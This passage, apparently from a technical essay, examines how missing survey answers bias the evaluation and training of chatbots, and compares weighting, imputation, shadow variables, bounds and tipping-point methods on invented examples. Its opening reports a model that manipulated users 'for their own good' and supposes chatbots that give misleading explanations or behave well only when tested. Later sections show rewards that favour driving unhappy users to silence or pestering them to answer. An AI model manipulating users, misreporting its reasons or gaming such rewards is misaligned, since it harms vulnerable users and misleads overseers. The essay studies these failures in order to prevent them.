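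Williams and colleagues let their trained model write out its reasoning before it replied. It almost always justified harmful replies by appealing to the user's wellbeing, even when that meant misreading the user's situation, and it was often willing to manipulate users supposedly for their own good. In rare cases, it stated a harmful motive openly. Its justifications changed along with its behaviour, even though the researchers hadn't trained it on written reasoning. They caution that such reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at a reply.

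If those results carry over, a chatbot that had drifted into dismissing distressed users might explain that it was encouraging independence or respecting boundaries. A developer couldn't tell from that explanation whether the chatbot was innocent or lying. The harm to users would be the same either way. Whether the chatbot understood the incentive would matter more for detection, since one that did might behave well when it recognised a test.

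### Giving no credit for silence

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose removing an incentive by changing what counts as a result of an action. A designer marks part of the world as "delicate", meaning that its proper state is hard to specify and manipulating it can easily do harm. The program then gets credit for the effects of its action except those that pass through the delicate part.

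For the survey, the delicate part would be whether a user answers. Instead of $E[O_a(Y_a-J)]$, where $a$ is the reply the chatbot gave, the program would increase

$$E[O_d\,(Y_a-J)]$$

Here $d$ is a default reply, chosen in advance, and $O_d$ records whether the user would have answered after it. Suppose 40% of distressed users would answer after the default reply. Helping then scores 0.40 × (5 − 6.3) = −0.52 and brushing the user off scores 0.40 × (3 − 6.3) = −1.32, so helping scores higher. The chatbot gains nothing from making the user go quiet, whether directly or by leaving her too miserable to reply.

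Farquhar and colleagues tested the idea in a version of Krueger's news simulation, treating readers' preferences as the delicate part. Preferences drifted less than under ordinary training, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. Readers' loyalty changed as much as before because the researchers had chosen not to protect it, since they considered it fair for a recommender to win loyalty through good service. A developer that copied their setup unchanged would leave the chatbot free to gain from which users stay or leave.

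The formula requires scores that nobody has, from people who would have answered after the default reply but stayed silent after being brushed off. In the example, the program needs scores from 40% of brushed-off users and has them from 5%. Farquhar and colleagues note that experiments generally can't identify such effects when they extend over more than one step, so a designer has to rely on a simulation or on further assumptions. A chatbot with no incentive to lose unhappy users could also still lose them by accident. In Farquhar and colleagues' simulation, preferences drifted somewhat even when the recommender chose articles at random.

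A cruder approach is to limit differences in response rates between groups. The developer could identify distressed users from their first message or an earlier survey, and penalise the policy for each one who doesn't answer. In the first invented case, a penalty of 1.08 points per silent user is just enough to make helping users score as well as brushing them off. This is the same as filling in the missing score with 5.22, so a high penalty has the drawbacks of a worst-score fill. The limit also does nothing for users who seemed well at first and came to harm later, and a policy can satisfy it by getting answers from the distressed users who have recovered.

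The simplest change is to keep the survey out of training and use it only to evaluate finished models. Training then can't reinforce a reply for making someone stop answering the survey. Choosing between versions by their survey results still exerts some selection pressure, as in Krueger's simulation, but much less than training on those results would. Picking one of eight versions conveys at most three bits of information, while training makes many small adjustments, each based on scores for particular replies. The pressure grows if developers study the results and adjust their training until the survey average rises.

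If the surveys are used only for evaluation, the chatbot no longer learns directly from how its users' lives turned out, which was the reason for wanting a delayed reward. The developer has to find out what makes one version better than another and change the training by other means. The mildest claim also remains true, because the developer will still release model B if the users it harmed don't answer the survey.

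## Weighting and imputing the missing scores

A developer who suspects that B is ahead because of missing answers can try to correct the average by giving extra weight to respondents who resemble the people who didn't answer, or by filling in the missing scores with plausible values. Both methods work if, and only if, the developer's records explain who answers.

### Weighting the people who answered

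Inverse probability weighting starts by estimating each user's chance of answering, $\hat p$, from the records. Each respondent then gets a weight of $1/\hat p$, and the developer takes the weighted average:

$$\hat\mu = \frac{\sum_i O_i Y_i/\hat p_i}{\sum_i O_i/\hat p_i}$$

Weighting counts a respondent with a 10% chance of answering as ten people, herself and nine similar people who didn't answer. This works only if scores are missing at random given the records, the estimate of $p$, the chance of answering, is correct, and everybody has some chance of answering, because weighting can't make up for a group in which nobody answers.

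In the invented model B, well users answer 50% of the time and harmed users 10%. The 350 respondents who score 7 therefore represent 700 people, and the 30 who score 3 represent 300. The weighted mean is 5.80, which equals the true mean.

If the records don't distinguish users who are well from those who were harmed, the best available estimate of the chance of responding is 38% for everyone. All respondents then get the same weight, and the mean stays at 6.68. A more sophisticated model of who answers wouldn't help, because it would use the same records.

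Even with the correct response probabilities, the weighted mean is imprecise because 30 harmed users represent 300. If 25 had answered instead of 30, the weighted mean would have been 5.95, and with 35 it would have been 5.67. Weighting removes an error of 0.88 points but nearly triples the standard error of B's mean, from about 0.055 to 0.16. A's true lead of 0.40 is then only a little over twice its standard error. In the uncorrected survey, the wrong model led by four standard errors, so that result looked more convincing than the corrected one.

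Mahrooghi and colleagues warn that such estimates become unstable when the chances of answering are small or poorly estimated. Analysts often cap the weights for this reason, but a cap brings back some of the bias. If each respondent to B's survey could count for at most five people, B's mean would be 6.29, again above A's 6.20.

### Filling in plausible scores

Multiple imputation uses the respondents to model how scores depend on the records. For each silent user, the program draws a score at random from the range that the model considers plausible, then averages the completed data. It repeats this perhaps twenty times, varying the model's parameters each time to reflect how uncertain they are. The final estimate is the average of the twenty averages, and its variance is

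$$V = V_{\text{within}} + \left(1+\frac{1}{m}\right)V_{\text{between}}$$

where $m$ is the number of completed datasets, $V_{\text{within}}$ is the usual sampling variance and $V_{\text{between}}$ measures how much the averages differ from one another. Entering a single prediction in each blank would leave out that second part and treat guesses as if they were answers.

This method also assumes that scores are missing at random. It needs a good model of the scores rather than of who answers. If B's records can't distinguish harmed users, the mean stays at 6.68, as it did with the learned predictor. About 92% of the respondents are at 7, so the program gives a 7 to roughly 571 of the 620 silent users, although only 350 of them are at 7. Repeating the draws measures the uncertainty in the 92%, but not the error from applying that figure to people who didn't answer.

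### Two chances to get the model right

Doubly robust estimation combines the two methods. It starts with a predicted score $\hat m(X)$ for every user, then corrects the average using the weighted prediction errors among respondents:

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i\left[\hat m(X_i)+\frac{O_i}{\hat p_i}\bigl(Y_i-\hat m(X_i)\bigr)\right]$$

The estimate is unbiased if either the predictions or the weights are right. Errors in correct predictions average zero, so wrong weights add no bias, and correct weights remove the bias from wrong predictions. The table shows this for model B, assuming the records show who came to harm.

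| Predicted scores (invented example) | Chances of answering used | Estimate for B |
|---|---|---|
| 7 for well users, 3 for harmed | 50% and 40% (wrong) | 5.80 |
| 6.68 for everybody (wrong) | 50% and 10% | 5.80 |
| 6.68 for everybody (wrong) | 50% and 40% (wrong) | 6.63 |

The name "doubly robust" can suggest more protection than the method gives, because both parts of the estimate rely on the same records. If the records don't reveal who came to harm, the doubly robust estimate is also 6.68. Mahrooghi and colleagues also point out that the choice of method makes no difference in simple cases. When the records divide people into a few groups and the analyst uses plain averages within them, weighting, prediction and the doubly robust formula all give the same number.

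### When the response model goes stale

The wrong chances in the table, 50% and 40%, are the correct ones for model A. A developer could easily make this mistake by tracing A's silent users, learning how often people at each score answer, and applying those rates to B. It wouldn't need to know which of B's silent users came to harm, because only respondents need weights and their scores are known. B's 350 well respondents would still stand for 700 people, but its 30 harmed respondents would stand for only 75. B's mean would be 6.61, and it would still beat A.

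Changing the chatbot changed how likely users were to answer the survey. *Causal Inference with Unmeasured Confounding from Nonignorable Missing Outcomes* (2023) allows for the same kind of effect in a study of constituents invited to an online chat session, since taking part could affect whether they answered the survey afterwards.

The developer could catch this mistake by adding up the weights, which should total about 1,000 users but total 775. If the developer had also sent the extra reminders described earlier, however, so that 450 well users answered, the weights would total 975, and a shortfall of 25 could easily be due to chance. B's mean would then be 6.69.

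Training makes the problem worse because the policy changes with every update. In principle, weighting repairs the gradient:

$$E\left[\frac{O}{p}\,(Y-b)\,\nabla\log\pi\right]=E\bigl[(Y-b)\,\nabla\log\pi\bigr]$$

This holds if $p$ is each user's actual chance of answering after the reply they received. In the earlier case of the distressed user, the average rewards become −1.3 for helping her and −3.3 for brushing her off, so training favours helping. But survey answers arrive six weeks late, so the response model is always fitted to data from an older chatbot. If it still put brushed-off users' chance of answering at 50% when the real figure had fallen to 5%, the average reward for brushing her off would be −0.33, and training would favour that reply again.

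### What a shadow variable adds

B's survey yields 350 sevens, 30 threes and 620 blanks. A population of 700 well and 300 harmed users would produce those numbers if the two groups answered at rates of 50% and 10%. So would a population of about 921 well and 79 harmed users if both groups answered at a rate of 38%. The true mean is 5.80 in the first case and 6.68 in the second, and no analysis of the survey can determine which is correct. Wang and colleagues cite a proof that this ambiguity can remain even when the analyst assumes specific formulas for both the scores and the chance of dropping out.

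A shadow variable can break the tie. It is a recorded quantity $Z$ that is related to the score but has no influence of its own on whether the score is observed:

$$Z \perp O \mid (X,Y) \qquad\text{and}\qquad Z \not\perp Y \mid (X,\,O=1)$$

Wang and colleagues give an example from a study of children's mental health in Connecticut, where some teachers' assessments were missing. Whether a teacher returned one might depend on what she thought of the child, but probably not on what the parents had separately reported. The parents' report could therefore act as a shadow variable for the teacher's. *Nonparametric Estimation of Path-specific Effects in Presence of Nonignorable Missing Covariates* (2024) uses alcoholic hepatitis as a shadow variable for incomplete records of people's drinking, since long-term drinking is one of the main causes of the disease.

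To see how this helps, suppose that every user of model B has named a relative, and that in May all the relatives report whether the user seems to be struggling. In this invented example they say yes for 80% of harmed users and 10% of well ones. That makes 310 users whose relatives are worried, of whom 35 answered with a 7 and 24 with a 3. Of the other 690, 315 answered with a 7 and 6 with a 3. The developer looks for one weight for sevens, $w_7$, and one for threes, $w_3$, that make the respondents add up to the right number of users in both groups:

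$$35\,w_7+24\,w_3=310 \qquad\qquad 315\,w_7+6\,w_3=690$$

The only solution is $w_7=2$ and $w_3=10$. These are the true weights, and they give a mean of 5.80. The developer has learned how strongly answering depends on the score without seeing any of the missing scores. An analyst who treated the relatives' reports as ordinary records, and assumed that scores were missing at random given them, would get 6.44 from the same numbers.

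This approach works only if, among users with the same score, having a worried relative doesn't affect whether they answer. *Nonparametric Estimation of Path-specific Effects* explains that the shadow variable should also vary about as much as the missing quantity does. A yes-or-no report is enough here because scores take only two values. For a scale from 0 to 10, the developer would need a shadow variable with at least eleven distinguishable levels, or a formula for how the chance of answering changes with the score. *Semiparametric Difference-in-Differences Estimation With Missing Not at Random Data* (2026) cautions that a shadow variable makes it possible to recover the answer but doesn't guarantee it, so analysts still have to check each case. If a shadow variable is available, *Identification, Doubly Robust Estimation, and Semiparametric Efficiency Theory of Nonignorable Missing Data*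 (2015) shows how to combine it with doubly robust estimation.

### Weighting patients who leave early

Wang and colleagues apply this idea to off-policy evaluation, which estimates how good a policy is from data collected under a different policy. Each person goes through a series of steps, each with a state, an action, a reward and a next state, until they drop out permanently. Their chance of dropping out may depend on the reward and state that go unrecorded when they leave.

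The method assumes that what happens next depends only on the current state and action, and that dropout depends only on the current step. It also requires that everyone has some chance of staying, that the formula for dropout has the right form, and that a valid shadow variable exists at every step.

The program first fits the dropout formula by balancing weighted counts against actual ones, much as in the example with the relatives. It then estimates $Q(S,A)$, the long-run value of taking action $A$ in state $S$, by solving

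$$\sum_{i,t}\frac{O_{i,t+1}}{1-\hat\lambda_{i,t+1}}\;\phi(S_{i,t},A_{i,t})\,\bigl[R_{i,t+1}+\gamma V(S_{i,t+1})-Q(S_{i,t},A_{i,t})\bigr]=0$$

The square bracket compares the estimated value with the reward $R$ plus the $\gamma$-discounted value $V$ of the next state. $Q$ is built from the features $\phi$, and $\hat\lambda$ is the estimated chance of dropping out. Without the weight, this would be a standard method applied to the remaining data. Averaging the estimated value over starting states then gives the policy's value.

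In simulations, people with higher rewards were more likely to drop out. With 500 people and ten steps, unweighted estimates of the policy's value were too low by 0.60 on average over 250 datasets, while weighted estimates were off by less than 0.02. Without weighting, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value 90% of the time with 500 people and only 82% with 1,000. Weighting hardly increased the spread of the estimates, but this was an easy test, because someone with a middling reward had only around a 10% chance of dropping out at any one step, whereas 90% of B's harmed users went silent.

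The intensive-care data came from patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. About 72% of them lacked a complete 48-hour record because they had died or left intensive care early. Wang and colleagues excluded the deaths and modelled early discharge. For the shadow variable they used the patient's previous score on the Glasgow Coma Scale, which measures consciousness. They argue that the previous score has no further bearing on discharge, given the patient's current condition. Weighting raised the estimates by at most 0.11, while the standard errors were 0.3 to 0.6. An increase is plausible because patients discharged early were probably healthier, but nobody knows the true values.

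The researchers therefore took 4,490 complete records and deleted parts of them using a rule they devised. They evaluated one policy that imitated the doctors and three learned by different algorithms.

| Policy | Complete records | Ignoring dropout | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating the doctors | 1.08 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| DQN | 2.16 | 1.44 | 2.23 |
| Dueling DQN | 2.37 | 1.67 | 2.45 |
| BCQ | 2.09 | 1.40 | 2.15 |

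Weighting recovers the level well. But the policies rank the same in every column, so the experiment doesn't test whether weighting can undo a reversal like the one between A and B. All four policies were judged from one set of records with one pattern of dropout, whereas A and B each cause their own pattern. Wang and colleagues also fitted their model of the deletions to the same measurements that the deletion rule used, and a developer couldn't count on having the measurements that explain dropout.

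### Filling in rewards from what happened next

Wei and colleagues avoid estimating the chance of answering altogether. In their setting, individual rewards go missing but the patient's condition stays on record, so the next recorded state can serve as the shadow variable without any extra measurement. They look for a bridge function $b$ that equals the reward on average, whatever the reward was:

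$$E\bigl[b(S_t,A_t,S_{t+1})\mid R_t,S_t,A_t\bigr]=R_t$$

In the example with the relatives, the bridge assigns one number to users with a worried relative and another to the rest. Among respondents who score 7, 10% have a worried relative, and among those who score 3, 80% do. The bridge numbers must average 7 among the first set of respondents and 3 among the second, which makes them about 1.86 for users with a worried relative and 7.57 for the rest. Filling in the missing scores with these numbers gives model B a mean of 5.80. Neither number is a sensible guess for any single user, since every user scores 3 or 7, but the errors cancel in the mean. Data from respondents are enough to learn the bridge because the shadow variable has no influence of its own on whether users answer.

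A weak shadow variable makes this very unstable. If relatives were worried about 30% of harmed users and 25% of well users, the two numbers would be −53 and 27. B's mean would then move by 0.08 points if one silent user's relative changed her mind.

Wei and colleagues assume that whether a reward is recorded depends only on the current state, action and reward. The next state must be informative about the reward, and detailed enough for a unique bridge to exist. Every reward must have some chance of being recorded and some chance of being missed. The policy being judged can't differ too much from the one that produced the data. It may respond to missing rewards, as a doctor might choose a gentler treatment when the last result is missing.

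The algorithm works backwards from the last step. At each step, it fits the bridge on recorded rewards by training one function to match them and a second to detect patterns in the first one's errors. It then fills in the missing rewards, adds the estimated value of all later steps, and fits a function that predicts this total from the state and action.

In simulations with 20%, 40% and 80% of rewards missing, the bridge method had the smallest error at every sample size. Its advantage grew with the number of steps. Over 32 steps with only 20% missing, ordinary imputation had a mean squared error above 100 million, because errors at each step carried over into the estimate for the step before. When rewards depended linearly on the state, the bridge method's advantage shrank, and with 80% missing, ordinary imputation did about as well.

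Wei and colleagues also used sepsis records, with 13,943 patients and ten four-hour steps. The reward was the improvement in a patient's organ-failure score. All the rewards were known, so the researchers deleted some, mostly low ones, and compared the resulting estimates with those from the full data.

| Rewards deleted | Full data | Bridge | Weighting | Ignoring blanks | Ordinary imputation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
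| 20% | 2.94 | 2.99 | 4.15 | 4.54 | 6.22 |
| 40% | 2.81 | 3.39 | 5.58 | 5.81 | 9.55 |
| 60% | 2.46 | 3.81 | 7.10 | 7.33 | 13.17 |
| 80% | 2.32 | 4.98 | 11.91 | 11.76 | 20.02 |

The full-data value falls because the policy lowers doses after a missing reward. Wei and colleagues say that the bridge stays close to the full-data value even when most rewards are missing. It is the closest of the estimates, but with 80% missing it is more than twice the full-data value, and Anthropic's September survey had 72% missing. The test conditions were also unusually favorable, because the recorded state includes the organ-failure score itself, so anyone could calculate a missing reward by subtracting one score from the next. The weighting column also isn't quite a test of Wang and colleagues' method, since they designed it for patients who leave for good and Wei and colleagues had to adapt it.

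### Looking for a shadow variable in a chatbot

Later usage is the closest thing a chatbot has to a next recorded state, and the developer knows it for every account. But if the survey appears only in the app, people who have left won't see it, so no respondents can represent them.

Sending the survey by email helps, but people who have left may still be less inclined to open it. Suppose that in May 90% of B's well users and 30% of its harmed ones are still active, and that active users answer 50% of the time and those who have left 30%, whatever their score. The respondent mean is then 6.03. Ordinary weighting by usage gives the true mean, 5.80. Treating usage as a shadow variable gives 5.33, which is further from the true mean than the uncorrected figure. It also implies that well users answer 58% of the time and harmed users 26%, rates plausible enough that the developer would not notice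 the error.

In practice, both usage and wellbeing probably affect who answers, so the developer would need usage as an ordinary record and something else as the shadow variable. The survey email could also affect usage by reminding people of the chatbot and bringing them back. And usage may be only weakly related to wellbeing. Anthropic's March data showed no clear correlation between the two, which would put a bridge function closer to the −53 and 27 than to the 1.86 and 7.57.

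An earlier wellbeing score is a better candidate, and it resembles the earlier coma score that Wang and colleagues used. It would certainly help to predict the later score. But two people who both score 3 in May may have had different scores in March. Someone who was already at 3 has no particular complaint, while Karin, if she was at 8 before the chatbot encouraged her to resign, has a good reason to ignore its maker's email. Her March score would then affect her chance of answering even after we account for her May score.

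Reports from relatives avoid some of this, but they require participants' consent, and some relatives don't answer either. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a shadow variable is hard to find, and when the choice of variable is in doubt, they recommend checking how much the results change.

### Learning a policy instead of judging one

Both papers estimate the value of a policy supplied in advance. In the sepsis experiment by Wei and colleagues, that policy was trained on the full data, before any rewards were deleted. Wang and colleagues leave the problem of learning a policy from such incomplete data to future work.

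Some related work does learn policies. In *Weighted Q-learning for optimal dynamic treatment regimes with nonignorable missing covariates*, Sun, Fu and Su (2023) look for the best rule for choosing medical treatments over several stages. All patients' outcomes are recorded, but some measurements of their condition are missing for reasons related to the unseen values. The algorithm starts with the last stage and uses the best result achievable there as the target for the stage before. If a late measurement is missing, so is the target, and whether it is missing may depend on its value. They weight the remaining patients using shadow variables, which they call nonresponse instruments, or try different assumptions about the missing data. *Robust estimation of optimal dynamic treatment regimes with nonignorable missing covariates* (2025) extends this work and explains why dropping incomplete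 cases or using multiple imputation can bias the result. Both papers use data that have already been collected, so the rule being learned can't change which measurements are missing.

*Contextual Bandit with Missing Rewards* (2020) describes a program that learns as it goes and fills in missing rewards by grouping similar situations. The program outperformed a standard method on several real datasets, but Mahrooghi and colleagues note that it assumes rewards are missing at random, at least among similar situations.

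The work of Mahrooghi and colleagues comes closest to what a developer would need. One of their algorithms allows outcomes to be missing because of their own value. For a given option and outcome, it relies on a recorded quantity that is unrelated to whether the outcome is observed. This is the main condition for a shadow variable. Choosing between A and B would fit this design. For outcomes missing at random, they also prove an upper limit on total regret that grows with the square root of the average of $1/p$. If the developer could tell from the records who came to harm, that average would be 2.1 for A's users and 4.4 for B's, so the limit would be about 1.8 times as high as with full answers.

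Nobody appears to have trained a chatbot with any of these corrections. One advantage of a bridge function for this purpose is that it stays valid when response rates change. A bridge learned from A's respondents would give the right mean for B even if B's harmed users never answered, provided that relatives noticed harm equally often under both models. But if B harmed people in ways that relatives noticed only half the time, the same bridge would put B at 6.31 and A at 6.20, so training a chatbot on that score would reward harm that relatives don't see.

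## Bounds that assume little about the missing scores

Weighting, imputation and bridge functions each give the developer one corrected average, which can be wrong if an assumption about the users who didn't respond is false. The developer can instead calculate the lowest and highest averages that are consistent with the answers received. Making fewer assumptions widens this range but makes it more likely to contain the true average.

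### Filling every blank with the lowest and highest score

The economists Joel Horowitz and Charles Manski set out the most cautious version in 2000. The analyst enters the lowest possible score for everyone who didn't answer and takes the average, then does the same with the highest possible score. The true mean must lie between the two results:

$$E[OY]+P(O=0)\,y_{\min}\;\le\;E[Y]\;\le\;E[OY]+P(O=0)\,y_{\max}$$

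The width of this range is the share of scores that are missing multiplied by the length of the scale. *Nonparametric bounds for causal effects in imperfect randomized experiments* (2020) notes that Horowitz and Manski assume nothing about why the data are missing.

On a scale from 0 to 10, the mean for the invented model A lies between 3.04 and 8.24, and the mean for B between 2.54 and 8.74. B could therefore be up to 5.70 points better or worse than A.

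With this many respondents, worst-case bounds could not have shown which model was better, whatever the respondents answered. Suppose all 480 of A's respondents had reported 0 and all 380 of B's had reported 10. A's true mean could still be as high as 5.2 and B's as low as 3.8. Worst-case bounds can show which of two models is better only if the two response rates add up to more than 100%, and here they add up to 86%.

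In practice the rates have to be much higher than that. If the people who didn't answer were typical of all users, about 96% of each model's users would have to answer before the bounds could confirm A's true lead of 0.40. The trial of twenty-minute advice conversations, which kept about 95% of its participants, would have fallen just short.

Lee (2008), in *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection*, met the same difficulty with Job Corps, an American programme that gives disadvantaged people aged 16 to 24 about eight months of residential training. Researchers randomly assigned applicants to the programme or to a comparison group. Lee wanted to know whether the programme raised hourly wages, but after four years more than 40% of the applicants had no job and therefore no wage to record. The worst-case bounds on the effect ran from −0.75 to 0.80 in the logarithm of wages, so the data were consistent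 with the programme halving wages or doubling them. Lee used the averages of the lowest and highest twentieth of wages ($2.46 and $15.96 an hour) as the extremes, and the true extremes would have given a wider range.

Anthropic's follow-up leaves a similar gap. The capabilities scale runs from one to five, according to Infobae's *Uno de cada cuatro jóvenes dice que hace algo peor* (2026), and 72% of the original participants gave no September score. Multiplying that share by the four-point length of the scale gives a range about 2.9 points wide, compared with a reported fall of 0.09. The September mean for all 2,192 people could be anywhere from 1.89 to 4.75. Anthropic did not report this range, which is calculated here from the published figures. The lower end is absurd, since it requires all 1,568 missing people to have chosen the lowest answer to every question, but excluding it still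 requires an assumption about those people.

### Trimming the extra respondents

Lee's own method adds one assumption, about who answers rather than what they would say. For the invented models, the assumption is that everyone who would answer under B would also answer under A. Economists call this monotonicity, because switching from B to A can lead more people to answer but can't lead anyone to stop answering.

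If that holds, B's 380 respondents are people who would answer under either model. A's 480 respondents include the same kind of people, plus about 100 who would have gone silent under B. The developer can calculate the size of this extra group from the response rates:

$$\frac{P_A(O=1)-P_B(O=1)}{P_A(O=1)}=\frac{0.48-0.38}{0.48}\approx 21\%$$

The developer doesn't know which of A's respondents are the extra ones, but can calculate both extremes. Dropping A's 100 lowest scores removes all 80 threes and 20 of the sevens, which leaves a mean of 7.00. Dropping the 100 highest leaves a mean of 6.16. B's respondents average 6.68, so B minus A lies between −0.32 and +0.53.

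That is much narrower than −5.70 to +5.70, but it describes only the people who would answer under either model. B harms 300 users, and the 270 of them who don't answer are left out of the calculation. Across all users, B is 0.40 points worse than A. This is outside the range but doesn't contradict it, because the range doesn't cover all users. A developer who overlooked this would believe that B could be at most 0.32 points worse overall.

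The restriction mattered less for Job Corps, because the wage effect among people who would have had a job either way is worth knowing. Ninety weeks after assignment, Lee's bounds put that effect between 4.2% and 4.3%, even though wages were missing for about 54% of people. After four years, he could still reject effects below −3.7% or above 11.2%. With a chatbot, the method may leave out the people a developer most needs to know about.

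Monotonicity may also be false. Lee gives the example of a programme that helps some people find work while its counselling leads others to leave the labour force for further education. A chatbot could easily have such mixed effects, and outcomes and response rates alone can't reveal them.

The method is most misleading when the response rates happen to match. In the earlier variation where extra reminders gave both models 480 respondents, the developer has nobody to trim, so the range shrinks to a single figure, which puts B ahead by 0.42. This looks exact but has the wrong sign. Monotonicity fails here because 100 people would answer only under A and another 100 only under B. For equal rates, Lee suggests the same kind of baseline check as Ghanem and colleagues, which would expose the problem in this example.

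Lee also describes bounds by Zhang and Rubin that don't require monotonicity. They use the fact that the people who would answer only under A can't outnumber those who wouldn't answer under B. But these bounds are informative only when the two response rates add up to more than 100%, so they can't help with A and B either.

Baseline records can narrow Lee's range but not the worst-case range, which allows any score for a user who doesn't respond, whatever the developer knows about her. At the original response rates, a developer who had identified the 300 fragile users before assignment could bound the two groups separately. Among the other 700, A and B each have 350 respondents, all scoring 7, so no trimming is needed and the difference is zero. Among the fragile users, A has 130 respondents and B has 30, all harmed. After trimming 100 of A's 130, B is somewhere between four points worse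 than A and equal to it. Combining the two groups gives a range from −0.32 to 0, which rules out B being better for the people who would answer under either model.

Samii, Wang and Zhou (2025), in *Generalizing Trimming Bounds for Endogenously Missing Outcome Data Using Random Forests*, narrow such bounds by using many characteristics at once, with a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees. A developer with long usage records could try the same method. The bounds would still give fragile users too little weight, because these users make up 30 of the 380 people the bounds describe, compared with 300 of the 1,000 who used the model.

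### How much worse the silent users would have to be

Most analysts are willing to say that some values for the missing scores are more plausible than others. In a tipping-point analysis, the analyst makes the missing scores steadily worse until the conclusion changes, then considers whether scores that bad are plausible.

*A Statistical Programmer's Guide to Tipping Point Analysis in SAS* (Xu, 2026) describes how this works in a drug trial. The programmer first fills occasional gaps, so that each patient's record is complete up to some point and empty afterwards. The programmer then uses multiple imputation to fill in the later scores, for instance assuming that patients who stop treatment fare like the reference group. Finally, the programmer shifts the imputed scores by a fixed amount, called delta, and repeats the analysis with larger and larger shifts.

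The natural starting assumption for the invented models is that silent users have the same average score as respondents, which puts B ahead by 0.35. Each model then needs its own delta.

| If A's silent users average this much below A's respondents (invented example) | B loses its lead once B's silent users average this much below B's respondents |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.57 |
| 0.5 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 1.40 |
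| 2 | 2.24 |

In the example, the true shifts are 0.26 for A and 1.43 for B, well past the tipping point. But a developer who used the same delta for both models would have to lower the silent users' scores by 3.5 points before B lost its lead. Those scores would then average about 3, as though nearly every silent user had come to harm. The developer would find that hard to believe and release B. A single delta leaves out the possibility that matters most in this comparison, that one model's silent users fared much worse than the other's.

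Drug regulators expect some analysis of this kind. The European Medicines Agency's guideline on missing data (EMA, 2024) advises that sensitivity analyses under different assumptions will almost always be necessary, because nobody can verify the assumptions behind the main analysis. In the United States, the FDA's *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021) covers sensitivity analysis and estimands, which are exact definitions of the effect that a trial should estimate. *Tipping Point Sensitivity Analysis for Missing Data in Time-to-Event Endpoints* (2025) argues that it is often unrealistic to treat patients who drop out as missing at random. PSI (2022), an association of statisticians in the drug industry, reports that tipping-point analysis has become popular in applications for drug approval. Its webinar on the method drew on six published FDA reviews.

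None of this guidance gives a threshold beyond which a shift becomes implausible. The National Research Council's *The Prevention and Treatment of Missing Data in Clinical Trials* (2010) accepts that choosing a method always involves some subjectivity. The PSI webinar relied on clinical input to interpret the results, and a 2026 American Statistical Association session planned to have industry and FDA statisticians discuss how clinically plausible such scenarios are. In a drug trial, doctors who have treated the disease for years can say what usually happens to patients who stop taking the drug.

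Nobody has comparable experience of people who stop answering a chatbot company's survey, but the pandemic mental health survey is one possible guide. Suppose that under both models, well users' odds of answering were 1.68 times those of harmed users, the ratio that survey found for new anxiety. If every user scored either 7 or 3, the corrected means would be 6.16 for A and 6.57 for B, so B would keep its lead. With A's mean at its true value of 6.20, B would lose its lead only if its ratio reached about 4.4. B's ratio is 9 in the invented example, where harmed users have a grievance against the company, though a reasonable reviewer might call even 4.4 far-fetched.

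The developer is also a poor judge of what range is plausible, because it may have spent months building B and be tempted to favor it. It could have outside reviewers set the plausible range for each model before anyone sees the scores. The range could still be wrong, but the developer could no longer choose it to suit the result.

Anthropic's reported fall in capabilities has a very low tipping point. If the scores of the 1,568 people who didn't answer in September had risen by an average of 0.04 points since March, they would have cancelled the 0.09-point fall among the 624 who did. A rise that small is plausible. Infobae reports that the fall shrank with age and that, from 35 upwards, it was small enough to be due to chance. The fall among people aged 18 to 24 would take more to cancel. If they answered at the overall rate of 28%, the scores of those who didn't answer would need to have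 risen by an average of about 0.11 to cancel a fall of 0.27. Past results from the same scale might help to judge whether that is likely, but Diario TI notes that Anthropic wrote its own questions rather than using validated scales.

### A lower bound as the reward

A cautious developer might train the chatbot to raise the lower end of the worst-case range. On a scale that starts at 0, this is the same as the worst-score fill described earlier, which counts every missing score as 0. A reply's expected reward is then the user's final score multiplied by her chance of reporting it. The table uses the earlier example of the distressed user who starts at 3, and adds a chatbot that doesn't help her but pesters her until she fills in the survey.

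| Reply (invented example) | Final score | Chance of answering | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help her in the chat | 5 | 50% | 2.50 |
| Brush her off | 3 | 5% | 0.15 |
| Refer her to a therapist who helps | 6 | 10% | 0.60 |
| Don't help, but press her to answer | 3 | 90% | 2.70 |

Helping her now receives a much higher reward than brushing her off. But pestering her receives the highest reward, even though it leaves her no better off, and the referral that would help her most receives less than a quarter of that.

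The problem gets worse as fewer people answer. If 28% of users answer and their scores average 6.5, making every user half a point happier would raise the lower bound by 0.14, and so would raising the response rate by about two percentage points. The model would probably learn to raise the response rate more easily, especially if the survey appeared inside the chat.

A rising lower bound doesn't prove that users are doing better either. The developer could be certain that a new model improved on model A only if the new model's lower bound was above A's upper bound of 8.24. That would require more than 82% of users to answer, even if every respondent reported a perfect 10.

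The developer could use a less pessimistic bound by assuming that silent users average one point below respondents, which gives 5.81 for A and 6.06 for B. This bound still favours B, and it brings back the reward for losing unhappy users. When a harmed user of A stops answering, the respondent mean rises, and so does the score assumed for every silent user. Losing a user who scores 3 would raise A's score unless the assumed gap were at least about seven points, which would put the silent users below zero on the scale. The worst-score fill doesn't reward losing unhappy users in this way because its fill value stays the same whoever answers.

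Lee's lower bound wouldn't make a safe reward either. It covers only users who would answer the survey under both versions, so it leaves out harm to any user who stops answering because of the new version.

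## Tracing the people who did not answer

The bounds for A and B are wide because so many scores are missing. Calculation alone can't supply those scores, but the developer can collect some of them. About a hundred for each model are enough to settle the comparison, if the developer picks people at random from those who did not answer and all of them reply this time.

### A random sample of the silent

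Hansen and Hurwitz (2004), in *The Problem of Nonresponse in Sample Surveys*, a reprint of work from 1946, advocate sampling twice. The survey organisation first sends everyone a cheap questionnaire. It then draws a random sample of the people who didn't return it and puts much more effort into reaching them, for instance by interviewing them in person. The estimate combines the two groups in proportion to their size:

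$$\hat\mu=\frac{n_1}{n}\,\bar y_1+\frac{n_2}{n}\,\bar y_{2m}$$

Of the $n$ users, $n_1$ answered the first survey, with mean $\bar y_1$, and $n_2$ didn't. The developer traces $m$ of those $n_2$ users, and their mean is $\bar y_{2m}$.

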